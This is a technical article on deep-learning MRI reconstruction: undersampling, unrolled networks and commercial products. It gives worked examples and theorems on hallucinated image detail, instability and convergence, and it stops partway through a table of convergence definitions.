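# Learned image reconstruction in MRI: convergence guarantees, unrolled networks and hallucinated detail

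## How MRI measurements become an image, and where learned components enter

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) produces images of soft tissue from the radio signals that hydrogen nuclei emit inside a strong magnetic field. It uses no ionising radiation and can show the same anatomy in many contrasts, but it is slow. According to *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (Çukur, Dar and colleagues, 2025), a standard brain examination takes 20 to 30 minutes and a whole-body examination takes 45 to 90. Patients move during that time, which spoils images. *Advancing MRI Reconstruction* (Safari, Eidex and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that motion costs $364,000 per scanner per year. Scanner makers have therefore looked for ways to produce a full image from less data, and since 2020 they have sold neural networks, trained on earlier scans, that compensate for the missing data.

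The time savings can be large. A musculoskeletal examination typically takes 15 to 30 minutes, while GE HealthCare gives a time of as little as 241 seconds for a comprehensive knee examination in a company announcement (*GE HealthCare Announces FDA Clearance of Sonic DL for 2D Imaging*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). The fast images may look as good as the slow ones, but a hospital that buys such a system still has to decide whether they could show a small cartilage tear that isn't in the knee or miss one that is. The answer depends on how much of the picture the scanner measured and how the software filled in the rest.

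### k-space, undersampling and coils

The raw data of an MRI scan are spatial frequencies, and the space they occupy is k-space. Magnetic field gradients make the phase of the signal vary with position, so that each sample is a weighted sum over the whole slice:

y(k) = ∫ x(r) e^(−2πi k·r) dr

Here x(r) is the signal strength from the tissue at position r. Each sample combines signal from every position in the imaged region. Samples near the centre of k-space carry the broad light and dark areas, and samples further out carry edges and fine texture. An inverse Fourier transform turns a complete grid of samples into an image. The grid spacing, Δk, sets the width of the field of view at 1/Δk, and the grid's extent from the centre sets the resolution.

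In the standard Cartesian scheme, the scanner fills k-space one line at a time, with a separate radio pulse for each line, so scan time grows with the number of lines. Skipping lines is called undersampling. The acceleration factor is the amount of data a full scan needs divided by the amount the scanner collects, so a 4× scan collects a quarter of the data.

If the scanner skips every second line, the spacing between lines doubles, the field of view halves, and the two halves of the anatomy overlap in the image. This is called aliasing, or fold-over. Each pixel of the folded image is the sum of two points that lie half the original field of view apart. If the sum is 7, the points may be 3 and 4, or 5 and 2, and both pairs would produce the same measurements. Changes to the image that leave the measurements unchanged make up the null space. Skipping lines at random spreads the overlap across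 the image, so that it looks like noise rather than a displaced copy of the anatomy. This makes the overlap easier to suppress but adds no measurements.

Receiver coils supply some of the missing equations. A modern scanner surrounds the body with an array of coils, each most sensitive to the tissue nearest to it. For example, if one coil picks up folded point x₁ at full strength and folded point x₂ at half, and another coil does the reverse, the two readings are x₁ + 0.5x₂ and 0.5x₁ + x₂. Solving these equations gives x₁ and x₂. Using differences in coil sensitivity this way is called parallel imaging. The SENSE method solves such equations in the image, whereas GRAPPA estimates each missing k-space sample from its collected neighbours across all coils.

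Solving these equations amplifies noise. With the weights just given, the noise in the recovered x₁ is about 1.5 times the noise in a single reading. If the coils overlap more, so that the weights are 1 and 0.9, the two equations become nearly identical and the noise rises to about 7 times that of a single reading. The geometry factor, or g-factor, measures this amplification and increases with acceleration. According to Safari and colleagues, it is one of the main reasons clinical parallel imaging usually stays between 2× and 4× acceleration.

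One line of algebra gathers all of this up:

y = Ax + e

MRI measurements are modeled as y = Ax + e, where x is the image, y is the k-space data from all the coils, and e is noise. The forward operator A multiplies the image by each coil's sensitivity map, takes the Fourier transform, and keeps only the k-space locations that the scanner sampled. A is based on known physics, but it is only as accurate as its sensitivity maps. The scanner estimates these maps from calibration data, and they become wrong if the patient moves after calibration. Reconstruction software can then fit the measurements closely and still produce a distorted image, because it uses an inaccurate A.

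### The classical problem

With a full grid of samples, the image that best fits the data in the least-squares sense is close to what an inverse Fourier transform gives directly. With an undersampled grid, least squares leaves either a whole family of equally good images or a single very noisy one. Classical methods therefore add a preference among images:

minimise over x:  ½‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

The term ½‖Ax − y‖² measures how far the data that a candidate image x would produce are from the data y that the scanner collected. It is small for every image consistent with the data, including images that differ only by a null-space change. The regulariser R is a penalty that distinguishes between these images, and the number λ sets how much misfit to the data is accepted for a given reduction in the penalty. Noise and fold-over remain if λ is too small, while the penalty overrides weak but genuine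 measurements if λ is too large.

For a long time researchers designed R by hand. A common choice is total variation, R(x) = ‖∇x‖₁, which adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. If it used squared differences instead, the penalty would be 100 for a single jump of 10 but only 10 for ten steps of 1, so edges would turn into ramps. With absolute differences the penalty is 10 in both cases, so edges survive. Melnyk and Neumayer (2026) explain in *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* that the result is an image made of constant patches with a few jumps between them. Real tissue doesn't quite fit this pattern, and total variation is known for block-like artefacts.

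Another choice is wavelet sparsity, R(x) = ‖Φx‖₁, where Φ is a transform that splits the image into small patterns at several scales. Most anatomy can be represented by a few large coefficients, whereas representing noise and scattered fold-over takes many small ones. Compressed sensing combines random undersampling with a sparsity penalty. Safari and colleagues note that it cannot fully recover fine texture, and they put its practical limit at an acceleration of about 2.5 to 3.

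Both penalties encode assumptions about what bodies look like, and those assumptions can be wrong for a particular patient. Reconstruction with either penalty can remove a small, faint lesion, because doing so lowers the penalty and barely worsens the fit to the data.

### One iteration, step by step

For penalties such as these there is generally no formula for the minimiser, so a computer has to approach it iteratively, and the standard way is the proximal gradient method. The method usually starts from the folded image Aᴴy, where Aᴴ, the adjoint of A, puts zeros in the empty k-space locations, applies the inverse Fourier transform and combines the coils. Each iteration has two halves.

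The step towards the data is

z = xₖ − ν Aᴴ(Axₖ − y)

In this expression, Axₖ is a simulated scan of the current image xₖ. Subtracting the real scan y gives the mismatch, Aᴴ converts that mismatch into image form, and the step size ν sets the size of the correction.

The step that applies the regulariser is

xₖ₊₁ = the image u that minimises ½‖u − z‖² + νλR(u)

This is the proximal step. It contains neither A nor y, so it involves no MRI physics. It computes an image close to z with a lower penalty, as a denoiser does. For wavelet sparsity with an orthogonal transform, the computer transforms z, moves every coefficient towards zero by νλ, sets any coefficient smaller than νλ in magnitude to zero, and transforms back. If νλ is 0.5, the coefficients 3.0, −0.2 and 0.7 become 2.5, 0 and 0.2.

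Let L be the largest factor by which AᴴA can stretch an image. Melnyk and Neumayer prove that if ν is below 1/L, and R satisfies mild conditions (it has a lower bound and never jumps upwards in the limit), then the quantity being minimised never rises from one iteration to the next. The smallest squared change between successive images also falls at least as fast as 1/K over K iterations. For penalties that are not convex, meaning that they may have several separate valleys, this does not guarantee that the images converge. Ever smaller changes can still add up to an endless drift, and the notes give an example, for plain gradient descent, of a path of infinite length. The Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition, a further requirement that most functions in practical use satisfy, rules out such drift for sequences that stay bounded.

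The proof works because both halves of the iteration help minimize the same objective function. If a network trained for some other purpose replaces the second half, the iteration may no longer be minimizing any function.

### Where trained networks enter

Learned methods differ in how much of this iteration they keep, and the simplest keep none. A U-Net, for example, turns the folded image into a clean one in a single pass. This convolutional network compresses the image to coarse scales and then rebuilds it. It is fast, but its basic form does not check the output against the measurements.

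An unrolled network keeps the step that moves the image towards the measured data and replaces the proximal step with a trained block. It runs for a fixed number of rounds, and its designers train all the rounds together to make the final image match a reference image.

Plug-and-play methods also replace the proximal step with a denoiser, but one trained separately and without reference to the scanner. The number of iterations is not fixed in advance, and the same denoiser can work with different sampling patterns.

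The most conservative option is to learn only the penalty R, as a function whose parameters are fitted to example images. Reconstruction is still a minimisation problem, and the form of R determines which theorems apply.

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns the distribution of fully sampled MR images by training to remove noise added to them. To reconstruct an image, it starts from pure noise and alternates between denoising and correcting the result to better match the measured data.

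In their tutorial, Çukur and colleagues group the field somewhat differently, by whether and when a method uses the scanner physics. They report that by 2025, networks that don't use the physics had reached commercial deployment. Physics-guided networks, which include unrolled designs, were mostly in clinical validation, with some approved products. Generative models were mainly a research subject. Çukur and colleagues rate them highly for visual detail but mark them down for susceptibility to hallucination.

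Most of these networks need complete scans as training examples. Hospitals normally discard raw k-space data once the image exists, so for years few groups had any to train on. The fastMRI dataset, which NYU Langone Health and Facebook's AI research group began to release in 2018, made fully sampled raw data from knee and brain examinations public. It became so central to the field that Safari and colleagues used its name as a search term for their review. Researchers delete part of the k-space data from a fully sampled scan, reconstruct an image from what remains, and compare it with the image from the full data. This procedure is limited because the undersampled scan is only simulated, using data from a patient who lay still for the slower, complete scan.

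### What scanner makers sell

Hospitals mostly get these methods as software options on a scanner. GE's AIR Recon DL was among the early ones, and GE Healthcare's *Shorter Scans and Better Image Quality* (2020) announced its clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In a December 2025 submission, which the firm Innolitics reproduces from FDA records, GE describes the software's limited task as removing noise and ringing. Ringing is the ripples that appear beside sharp edges because the scanner collects only a limited region of k-space. The software shortens scans indirectly, by making a faster and noisier acquisition acceptable.

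GE's Sonic DL, by contrast, reconstructs images from highly undersampled data, according to the FDA record of June 2025, also available through Innolitics (2025). At that time it was for moving images of the heart and certain 3D scans. The clearance GE announced on 30 November 2026 adds 2D imaging. When GE filed for that clearance, it said the extension would bring deep-learning acceleration to up to 85% of MR examinations, as reported in AuntMinnie's *GEHC unveils MR research tools at ISMRM*.

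Siemens Healthineers' *Deep Resolve* is a family of programs. Deep Resolve Gain maps where the noise is strongest and uses that map in iterative denoising, while Deep Resolve Boost uses a trained network to reconstruct the image from raw data. Siemens Healthineers describes Deep Resolve Sharp as a deep neural network that improves sharpness and resolution. Gain or Boost usually runs first, followed by Sharp, according to Siemens Healthineers (2024). A diagram in the same article labels part of the processing "cascades", a common word for the repeated blocks of an unrolled network, which suggests that at least one component has that design.

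Philips (2025) advertises that SmartSpeed Precise makes scanning up to three times faster and images up to 80% sharper. Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Clears SmartSpeed Precise MRI Software from Philips* describes the product as Philips's existing Compressed SENSE acceleration with two added AI engines, one for denoising and one for sharpening. Canon and United Imaging also sell deep-learning reconstruction for their scanners. Companies outside the scanner industry offer add-ons. Hall (2026) reported in April that the FDA had cleared AIRS Medical's SwiftMR for use together with the scanner makers' own deep-learning software, so networks from two companies may now affect the same image.

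The speedup claimed for these products depends on the baseline. GE says Sonic DL reduces scan time by up to 86% "compared to fully sampled acquisitions", an acceleration of up to about 7×. Few hospitals run fully sampled scans, however. Compared with a routine protocol that already uses parallel imaging at 2× to 4×, the same scan would be roughly 1.8 to 3.6 times faster.

For a buyer, the more important difference is between software that cleans up an image from ordinary sampling and software that compensates for k-space data the scanner never collected. A denoiser can erase a faint lesion even though the measurements contained it. With heavy undersampling, the scanner may not have measured part of the evidence for the lesion in the first place.

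### Hallucination, instability and lack of convergence

People discussing whether learned reconstruction is safe tend to conflate three problems that have different causes. A method can have any one of them without the others.

A hallucination is realistic detail that the patient does not have, or real detail missing from an image that still looks plausible. Çukur and colleagues call these leakage and loss. In their account, hand-made penalties tend towards loss, by smoothing or dimming fine structures, while networks trained on a population risk leakage of features that were common among the training patients. They also show a brain slice reconstructed in several ways. The deep-learning methods had lower error than the classical ones, and a supervised unrolled network suppressed artefacts best, but its image contained a few subtle synthetic features. One slice is not enough to estimate how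 often this happens, but it shows that an image with low error can still contain invented detail. Data consistency does not rule out hallucination either. In the fold-over example, a reconstruction of 5 and 2 agrees exactly with the measurement, although the patient's true values are 3 and 4.

A reconstruction method is unstable if a very small change in the measurements y causes a large change in the image. This can happen without a neural network, as in the example of two coils with weights of 1 and 0.9, but there the error looks like noise and a radiologist can see it. The worry about trained networks is that the change might look like anatomy. For the classical problem, Melnyk and Neumayer prove a form of stability under certain conditions on R. If the measurements approach a limit, and the problem for that limit has a single minimiser, the reconstructions approach that minimiser. In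 general this convergence is only weak, but for images with finitely many pixels weak convergence is the same as ordinary convergence. The theorem gives no rate, so it does not bound the change that a given amount of noise can cause.

An iterative algorithm fails to converge if further iterations would keep changing the image, so the final image depends partly on when someone chose to stop. This does not apply to a U-Net, which has no iterations. Designers of an unrolled network fix the number of iterations in advance and train it to give a good image after the last one, but not to ensure that more iterations would leave that image unchanged.

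Melnyk and Neumayer motivate their interest in explainability and convergence guarantees with medicine, where one wants to be confident that an abnormality in the image is physical and not an artifact of the method. Convergence removes the dependence on when the algorithm is stopped, but the image the algorithm converges to may still contain such an artifact. Software that ignored the scan and returned the same healthy knee for every patient would be stable and trivially convergent, but would miss every tear.

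## Establishing what the measurements leave undetermined

The sampling pattern, the coils and the noise determine which differences between patients show up in the data from a fast MRI scan, so a hospital can assess the scan before choosing the reconstruction software.

### A scan of four pixels

Take an image that is just a row of four pixels, x₀ to x₃. A full scan collects four Fourier coefficients, numbered 0 to 3. A 2× scan might collect only coefficients 0 and 2:

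y₀ = x₀ + x₁ + x₂ + x₃

y₂ = x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − x₃

The images (3, 1, 3, 1) and (5, 1, 1, 1) both give the data (8, 4). Half the sum of the two coefficients is x₀ + x₂, and half their difference is x₁ + x₃. The scan therefore fixes these totals at 6 and 2, but not how each divides between its two pixels, which is fold-over again. The null space contains every image of the form (a, b, −a, −b), because adding one leaves both totals unchanged. The two images above differ by one of these, (2, 0, −2, 0).

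The distance between the two candidate images is √(2² + 2²), or 2.83. The distances from any image a method returns for the data (8, 4) to the two candidates add up to at least 2.83, so the method errs by at least 1.41 on one of them. The midpoint, (4, 1, 2, 1), achieves this minimum, but it is neither patient's image. *On the existence of optimal multi-valued decoders and their accuracy bounds* (2023) gives a similar example, with two possible images a distance of 2 apart. There, the midpoint has a worst-case error of 1, which rises to 2 if the method may return only realistic images. In the four-pixel scan, the same restriction raises the worst-case error from 1.41 to 2.83. A method that returns only realistic images can therefore have twice the worst-case error of one that returns a blurred compromise.

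A second coil that picks up only the first two pixels removes the ambiguity. If the scanner records the same two coefficients from it, its data are x₀ + x₁ and x₀ − x₁, or (4, 2) for the image (3, 1, 3, 1) and (6, 4) for the image (5, 1, 1, 1). These numbers give x₀ and x₁, and the coefficients from the first coil then give x₂ and x₃, so a trained network doesn't need to fill in any missing information.

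Real coils have overlapping sensitivities. If the second coil picks up the first two pixels at full strength and the other two at 0.9, the null space still contains only the zero image, but the two candidates' data now differ by only 0.28, a tenth of the distance between the images. Noise of size 0.14 in each scan is enough to make the data coincide.

The same thing happens at full size. For a single-coil image of 256 × 256 pixels at 4× acceleration, the scanner collects 16,384 numbers for 65,536 unknowns, which leaves a null space of 49,152 dimensions, as Gottschling, Antun and colleagues point out in *The troublesome kernel* (2020). Eight coils would collect 131,072 numbers, twice the number of unknowns, but the data from neighbouring coils partly overlap. In a clinical scan, the uncertain changes therefore include every change to the image that alters the data by less than the noise, not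 only those in the null space.

### Two definitions of hallucination

Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, define hallucination by splitting the image into two parts. They decompose the forward operator into independent image patterns, each of which contributes to the data with its own strength. Patterns above a chosen strength make up the measurable part of an image. The rest belong to what they call the generalised null space, so a pattern that contributes very weakly counts as unmeasured. In the single-coil example, (5, 1, 1, 1) has the measurable part (3, 1, 3, 1) and the null-space part (2, 0, −2, 0).

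The measurable part and the null-space part each have their own error map. For the measurable part, the map compares the reconstruction with what the strong patterns give directly from the data. Anyone with the data can compute this map, and a data-consistency step can correct the errors it reveals. For the null-space part, the map compares the reconstruction with the true image, which an ordinary clinical scan does not provide. The errors that data consistency cannot correct therefore cannot be computed from such a scan either.

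The null-space map is set to zero at every pixel where the reconstruction's own null-space part is zero. Bhadra and colleagues added this rule so that an image made without any prior assumptions never counts as hallucinated. As a result, the map shows detail that the reconstruction invents but can miss detail that it loses. If the true image is (3, 1, 3, 1) and the software returns (5, 1, 1, 1), the map shows the invented contrast. If the true image is (5, 1, 1, 1) and the software returns (3, 1, 3, 1), the map is blank, although a bright pixel has disappeared.

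Bhadra and colleagues tested the maps on simulated single-coil brain scans at 3× acceleration. They compared a U-Net trained on 2,500 adult images with total variation and with a deep image prior, which is an untrained network fitted to one scan at a time. On adult images, the U-Net had visibly smaller null-space errors because the other two methods smoothed away fine structure. On children's images from a different dataset, its errors were comparable to theirs and included false structures. In one adult image, all three methods also showed a false structure caused by phase errors that the researchers had added to the data. Under the null-space definition, this structure is not a hallucination, since it did not come from the method's assumptions, but it would still mislead a radiologist.

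Gottschling and colleagues define hallucination in terms of detail transfer instead. A detail is a local feature, such as a small lesion, whose presence or absence is clearly visible and matters for the task. A method hallucinates if it wrongly carries a detail from one image, typically a training image, over to another. The definition also covers missing lesions, because a method can carry over a lesion's absence. *The Troublesome Kernel* has since passed peer review and appeared in SIAM Review in 2025.

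### How accuracy on one image causes an error on another

Let x be a patient's image and x_det a detail that barely changes the measurements, so that ‖Ax_det‖ ≤ δ for some small δ, although x_det itself is large. Suppose a method reconstructs x + x_det from its measurements to within δ. Let L be the method's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference between two sets of measurements. Gottschling and colleagues prove that if the method is then applied to measurements of x alone, with any noise of size up to δ, it returns x + x_det to within (1 + 2L)δ.

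The bound follows from the triangle inequality. The noisy data of x differ from the data of x + x_det by at most 2δ, at most δ from the noise and at most δ from the detail, so the method's reconstructions from them differ by at most 2Lδ. The reconstruction of x + x_det is itself off by at most δ, which gives a total of (2L + 1)δ. With δ = 0.01 and L = 5, the method returns an image within 0.11 of x + x_det when the true image is x, while the detail might have a size of 2 or 3.

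The argument also applies to stable methods. A smaller L makes the bound tighter, so a very stable method reproduces the false detail more faithfully. A network that returns the same knee image for every patient has L = 0. Gottschling and colleagues use a constant network like this to prove that every family of networks contains one that hallucinates. That part of the theorem therefore shows only that hallucination is possible and provides no evidence about networks that people would actually train.

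Their evidence about trained networks comes from a demonstration with a U-Net, which they trained to reconstruct 256 × 256 brain images from 20% of k-space, a 5× acceleration. The training set was 1,200 fastMRI images and one extra slice, into which they had inserted two artificial details: a Mickey Mouse figure designed to lie in the null space, and a "thumb" that clearly affected the data. The trained network reproduced this slice accurately. They then gave it data from the same brain with only the thumb, and with neither detail. The network added the Mickey Mouse figure both times, but showed the thumb only when it was present.

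The demonstration confirms the mechanism, including the prediction that only the unmeasured detail would transfer. But real lesions do not have shapes designed to vanish from the data, and the test used a brain from the training set, so the result doesn't indicate how often such errors would occur in a hospital.

A larger test set would not rule the problem out. For any finite set of training and test images on which a method is accurate to within δ, Gottschling and colleagues construct larger collections that contain this set and on which the method gets almost every new image wrong by one detail. They add variants of one original image, each with a detail that hardly affects the data. The method reconstructs all the variants as the original, so their details disappear. The theorem does not establish whether real patients resemble such a collection. Gottschling and colleagues also prove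 that an algorithm with full knowledge of the collection can avoid these errors. However, the algorithm in their proof works by identifying which member of the collection matches the noiseless data, which requires a list of possible images that a hospital does not have for its future patients.

### The trade-off between accuracy and stability

A method could try to get both images right. With the overlapping coils, the data of the two candidates differ by 0.28 and the images by 2.83. To recover both exactly, a method must turn the small difference into the large one, a tenfold magnification. Gottschling and colleagues prove a general version that allows for small errors. If the data of two images x and x′ lie within η of each other, and a continuous method recovers both images to within η, then near the data of x it magnifies some changes by at least

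(‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / η

For the overlapping coils, with η = 0.28, this comes to 8. If the second coil picked up the last two pixels at 0.99 instead of 0.9, it would come to 98. The magnification also creates hallucinations. Noise equal to the difference between the two data sets would turn the scan of (3, 1, 3, 1) into the scan of (5, 1, 1, 1), and the method would show a bright pixel that the patient doesn't have.

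When two different images give nearly the same measurements, a network can stay stable only by reconstructing one or both less accurately. Gottschling and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with three networks of the same design, trained on 25,000 synthetic images of ellipses with about 17% of k-space sampled. One was trained on noiseless data, one on slightly noisy data and one on very noisy data. The network trained without noise was the most accurate but the least stable against perturbations designed to do the most harm. The network trained with the most noise was the most stable, but it failed to reproduce a word inserted into a test image, while the other two reproduced it well.

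Ordinary training does not aim to minimize the worst-case error. In the single-coil example, the midpoint (4, 1, 2, 1) has the smallest worst-case error, but it is not any patient's image, so it never serves as a reference image. A network that closely fits the reference image (3, 1, 3, 1) therefore produces something other than the midpoint. Gottschling and colleagues prove that for some collections of images, any suitably stable method with a small error on the training images has a larger worst-case error than the best achievable.

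They also conclude that hallucinations and instabilities, where they occur, are not rare events. The theorem behind this is weaker than that conclusion suggests. If the noise can take any value, the probability that it triggers a failure is above zero, but this could mean one scan in ten or one in a trillion. They do obtain probabilities close to one, but for noise whose average is the harmful perturbation itself, whereas scanner noise is usually modeled with an average of zero.

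### Bounds on the size of the error

The worst-case kernel size extends the four-pixel calculation to any scan. It is the largest distance ‖x − x′‖ between two plausible images for which

Ax + e = Ax′ + e′

for some noise e and e′, each smaller than ε. The midpoint argument carries over, so every method has a worst-case error of at least half the kernel size. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, take this bound from the earlier work on optimal decoders and add results on detail transfer. Most of them concern data-consistent methods, meaning those whose image would have produced the measurements to within ε.

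Suppose a data-consistent method shows a lesion that the patient does not have. The patient's noise-free data lie within ε of the measurements, and so do the data that the reconstructed image would have produced. These two sets of data therefore differ by at most 2ε, so ‖Ax_det‖ ≤ 2ε. The same reasoning applies to a lesion that the method removes. In the overlapping-coil example, the detail changes the data by 0.28, so a data-consistent method cannot wrongly add or remove it if the noise is below 0.14.

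If the method also returns only plausible images, its error cannot exceed the kernel size, because the patient's image and the reconstruction are then both plausible and fit the same measurements.

Some transfers are unavoidable. Let D be the largest distance between any two plausible images that fit the same measurements. Whatever image a method returns, at least one of these plausible images lies D/2 or more away from it, and that image could be the patient's. If it is, and the returned image is also plausible and fits the data, the scan shows a realistic but false detail. Iagaru and colleagues prove this for data-consistent methods whose possible outputs for a given scan lie close together, and also for methods so stable that noise hardly changes their output. They call the unavoidable details small, but only relative to D, so a false detail can be a tumour if the plausible images differ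 by one.

Training for stability, for instance by adding noise to the training data, is a common recommendation. Gottschling and colleagues suggest it can reduce both instabilities and hallucinations. Iagaru and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier paper, write that adding noise does not protect against hallucinations. Both can be right, because added noise discourages a network from reading detail into tiny differences in the data, which removes the hallucinations that come from instability. It cannot help when two plausible patients give the same data and the network must still produce one realistic image. In that case Iagaru and colleagues see no remedy except to change the problem, for example by collecting more informative data.

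To illustrate the effect of noise, researchers trained a network to sharpen low-resolution handwritten digits and inspected its first 100 test images. They found no hallucinations without noise, some at the lower of two noise levels, and more at the higher level, as the kernel size also grew. Without noise, the calculated kernel size was zero because no two digits in the dataset had exactly the same low-resolution version. The true kernel size may be larger, since a finite set of examples can only underestimate it. This problem is greater for MRI. A search through more than 16,500 fastMRI brain slices found no two whose data were close enough to count as the same scan with different noise.

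### How far the limits reach

No method, including total variation minimization, can have a worst-case error below half the kernel size, whether or not it is trained. The image (3, 1, 3, 1) has a total variation of 6, while (5, 1, 1, 1), which fits the same data, has one of 4. Software that chooses the image with the lowest total variation among those that fit the data will therefore never return (3, 1, 3, 1), even when it is the true image.

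Iagaru and colleagues also apply their result on unavoidable transfers to total variation. This application is less secure, because the theorem assumes that a method returns only plausible images, and the block-like images that total variation produces may not be plausible. They can be as wrong as plausible ones, but they are easier to recognise as artificial.

Gottschling and colleagues see an advantage in older methods based on sparsity. Suppose all the relevant images are nearly sparse and the scan has the robust null space property, which means roughly that no sparse image is nearly invisible to the scan. Two such images with similar data must then be similar themselves, so a large detail cannot transfer between them. A similar argument works for the four pixels. If the signal is never negative and at most one jump occurs between neighbouring pixels, then (5, 1, 1, 1) is the only image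 that fits the data (8, 4).

The guarantee holds only when the assumption does, so a patient whose image is (3, 1, 3, 1), with three jumps, would still get the wrong picture. Gottschling and colleagues do not count this as a hallucination, arguing that nobody should expect the method to recover an image outside its assumed class. A radiologist may find that distinction unhelpful. They also make the more practical argument that when sparsity methods fail, the errors tend to look like wavelet artefacts rather than anatomy.

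None of these theorems shows how common such pairs of images are; only patient data can. Suppose that of every ten patients whose data are (8, 4), nine have the image (3, 1, 3, 1) and one has (5, 1, 1, 1). Software that always returns (3, 1, 3, 1) has no error for the nine and an error of 2.83 for the tenth. A network trained to minimise the squared error would ideally return the weighted average, (3.2, 1, 2.8, 1), for all ten. Every patient's reconstruction would then have a tenth of the contrast between the first and third values that only the rare patient's image has. The kernel size would be the same if the rare patient were one in a million.

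The 2ε condition is also conservative, because it allows for noise that exactly imitates a lesion, which is very unlikely when real noise spreads over thousands of samples. With 16,384 samples and a noise level of σ in each, ε has to be about 128σ to cover typical noise, so only details that change the data by more than about 256σ meet the condition. A detector given the lesion's shape and position in advance could find it even if it changed the data by only a few σ.

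A physicist can calculate ‖Ax_det‖ for a lesion of a given size, contrast and position from the sampling pattern and the coil sensitivity maps, without running a reconstruction. If the result is well above 2ε and A is accurate, no data-consistent method can invent or remove that lesion. If it is below about σ, no method can reliably recover the lesion from the scan without more data or less noise. Between these values, whether a real lesion appears in the image depends on the reconstruction method.

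## Judging an unrolled network: how it works and why it has no convergence guarantee

When the scan data do not determine a lesion, its appearance in the image depends on the reconstruction method, which in MRI research is often an unrolled network. *Deep Equilibrium Architectures for Inverse Problems in Imaging* (Gilton, Ongie and Willett, 2021) reports that most of the top entries in the fastMRI challenge, a public competition on the fastMRI dataset, were unrolled networks. The layers of an unrolled network copy the steps of an algorithm proven to converge, but training replaces the parts that the proof depends on.

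### From learned ISTA to MoDL

The iterative soft-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA, is the proximal gradient method with a sparsity penalty. If x holds the wavelet coefficients of an image and S shrinks each coefficient towards zero by a threshold, one iteration is

xₖ₊₁ = S(W₁y + W₂xₖ)

with W₁ = νAᴴ and W₂ = I − νAᴴA, where I leaves an image unchanged. Mukherjee, Hauptmann and colleagues (2022), in *Learned reconstruction methods with convergence guarantees*, trace unrolling to Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun, who turned this iteration into a network, learned ISTA, in 2010. They fixed the number of iterations and let training choose the matrices and thresholds. A classical algorithm has to take steps that are safe for any image, whereas a trained one can take larger steps that happen to suit its training examples.

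Hammernik, Klatzer and colleagues (2017), in *Learning a Variational Network for Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI Data*, brought the idea to clinical scans with several coils. Each of the ten steps in their variational network is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − Σᵢ Kᵢᵀφᵢ(Kᵢxₜ) − λₜAᴴ(Axₜ − y)

The last term is the familiar step towards the data. In the middle term, a filter Kᵢ picks out a local pattern such as an edge, a learned curve φᵢ determines how strongly to reduce it, and the reversed filter Kᵢᵀ writes the change back into the image. Each step has its own 48 filters, 48 curves and one data weight. With 242 numbers per filter and 31 per curve, that makes 13,105 parameters per step and 131,050 in all. Training used 200 slices from ten patients for each combination of contrast, sampling pattern and acceleration. The trained network reconstructed a slice in 193 milliseconds, while a compressed-sensing method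 with 1,000 iterations took 11.7 seconds.

Aggarwal, Mani and Jacob (2017), in *MoDL*, used the same weights at every step. Their network alternates between a trained denoiser D and a step that balances the denoised image against the data:

zₖ = D(xₖ)

xₖ₊₁ = (AᴴA + λI)⁻¹(Aᴴy + λzₖ)

With a single coil, the second line replaces each measured k-space sample with a weighted average of the measurement and the value implied by the denoised image, where λ is the weight on the latter. If the scanner measured 8, the denoised image implies 6 and λ is 1, the new value is 7. Where the scanner took no measurement, it keeps the value from the denoised image. With several coils, the samples can't be updated separately like this, so the network runs the conjugate gradient method, a standard numerical solver, inside each step.

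MoDL looks more like a classical method than the variational network does, because Aggarwal and colleagues derive it from one objective, ‖Ax − y‖² + λ‖x − D(x)‖². However, each update of x treats D(x) as constant, so if the iterations converged, they would generally converge to an image that does not minimise the objective. Aggarwal and colleagues call convergence guarantees "not too relevant" for their network because iterating it to convergence would be impractical.

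### The end-to-end variational network, term by term

Sriram, Zbontar and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Variational Networks for Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, replaced the small filters with U-Nets and moved the iteration from the image to k-space. Their network has 12 steps, which they call cascades. Let sₜ be the estimate of the complete k-space data of all coils after t cascades, starting from the measurements y with zeros in the empty positions. One cascade computes

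sₜ₊₁ = sₜ − νₜM(sₜ − y) + G(sₜ)

The mask M keeps the values at positions the scanner sampled and sets the rest to zero, so the term −νₜM(sₜ − y) moves the estimate towards the measurements. If the scanner measured 8 at some position, the current estimate is 7 and the learned step size νₜ is 0.5, this term raises the estimate to 7.5. The term is zero at unsampled positions.

The learned correction G supplies everything else. It transforms each coil's k-space data into an image, combines the coil images into one using the coil sensitivity maps, and passes the result through a U-Net. It then multiplies the U-Net's output by each coil's map and transforms the results back to k-space. Because the U-Net works on the combined image, the same network can process scans with different numbers of coils.

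Another small network estimates the sensitivity maps from the fully sampled centre of k-space, one coil at a time. A final operation scales the maps so that their squared magnitudes add up to 1 at every pixel. Older methods estimate the maps separately and do so poorly when the scanner collects few central lines, which is when the learned maps help most. Because the maps are part of the forward operator, part of that operator is now learned too. The training loss never compares the learned maps with measured ones, so they may take whatever values make the final image score well.

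After the last cascade, the software transforms each coil's data into an image and combines these images by taking the square root of the sum of their squared magnitudes. Training adjusts all roughly 30 million parameters together to maximise the structural similarity index (SSIM) between the combined image and the reference. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images.

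On knee scans at 4× with evenly spaced lines, the original variational network scored 0.818. Replacing its filters with U-Nets raised the score to 0.919. Moving to k-space then raised it to 0.922, and learning the maps raised it to 0.923. Nearly all of the gain came from the larger learned component, which is the part the classical theory covers least. Sriram and colleagues caution that such scores are only a rough guide and call for rigorous clinical validation before use.

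The last cascade adds G after the pull towards the data, and no data step follows, so the network's output need not be data-consistent. In the example above, a correction of −0.9 would leave the final estimate at 6.6, further from the measured 8 than before. Data-consistent methods are guaranteed not to invent or remove a clearly measured lesion, but that guarantee does not automatically cover this network. A hospital or an assessor can check any scan for data consistency by comparing the final k-space estimate with the measurements.

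*Deep Unrolled Networks in Representation Space Applied to MRI Reconstruction* (2026) changes the scheme by applying the same gradient update to a representation of the image, since even networks that work on both images and k-space return to the image to compute data consistency.

### Four meanings of convergence

Mukherjee and colleagues distinguish four properties that researchers may have in mind when they describe a reconstruction method as convergent.

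| Property | Condition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point convergence | The successive images approach an image that another iteration would leave unchanged | Whether that image is any good |
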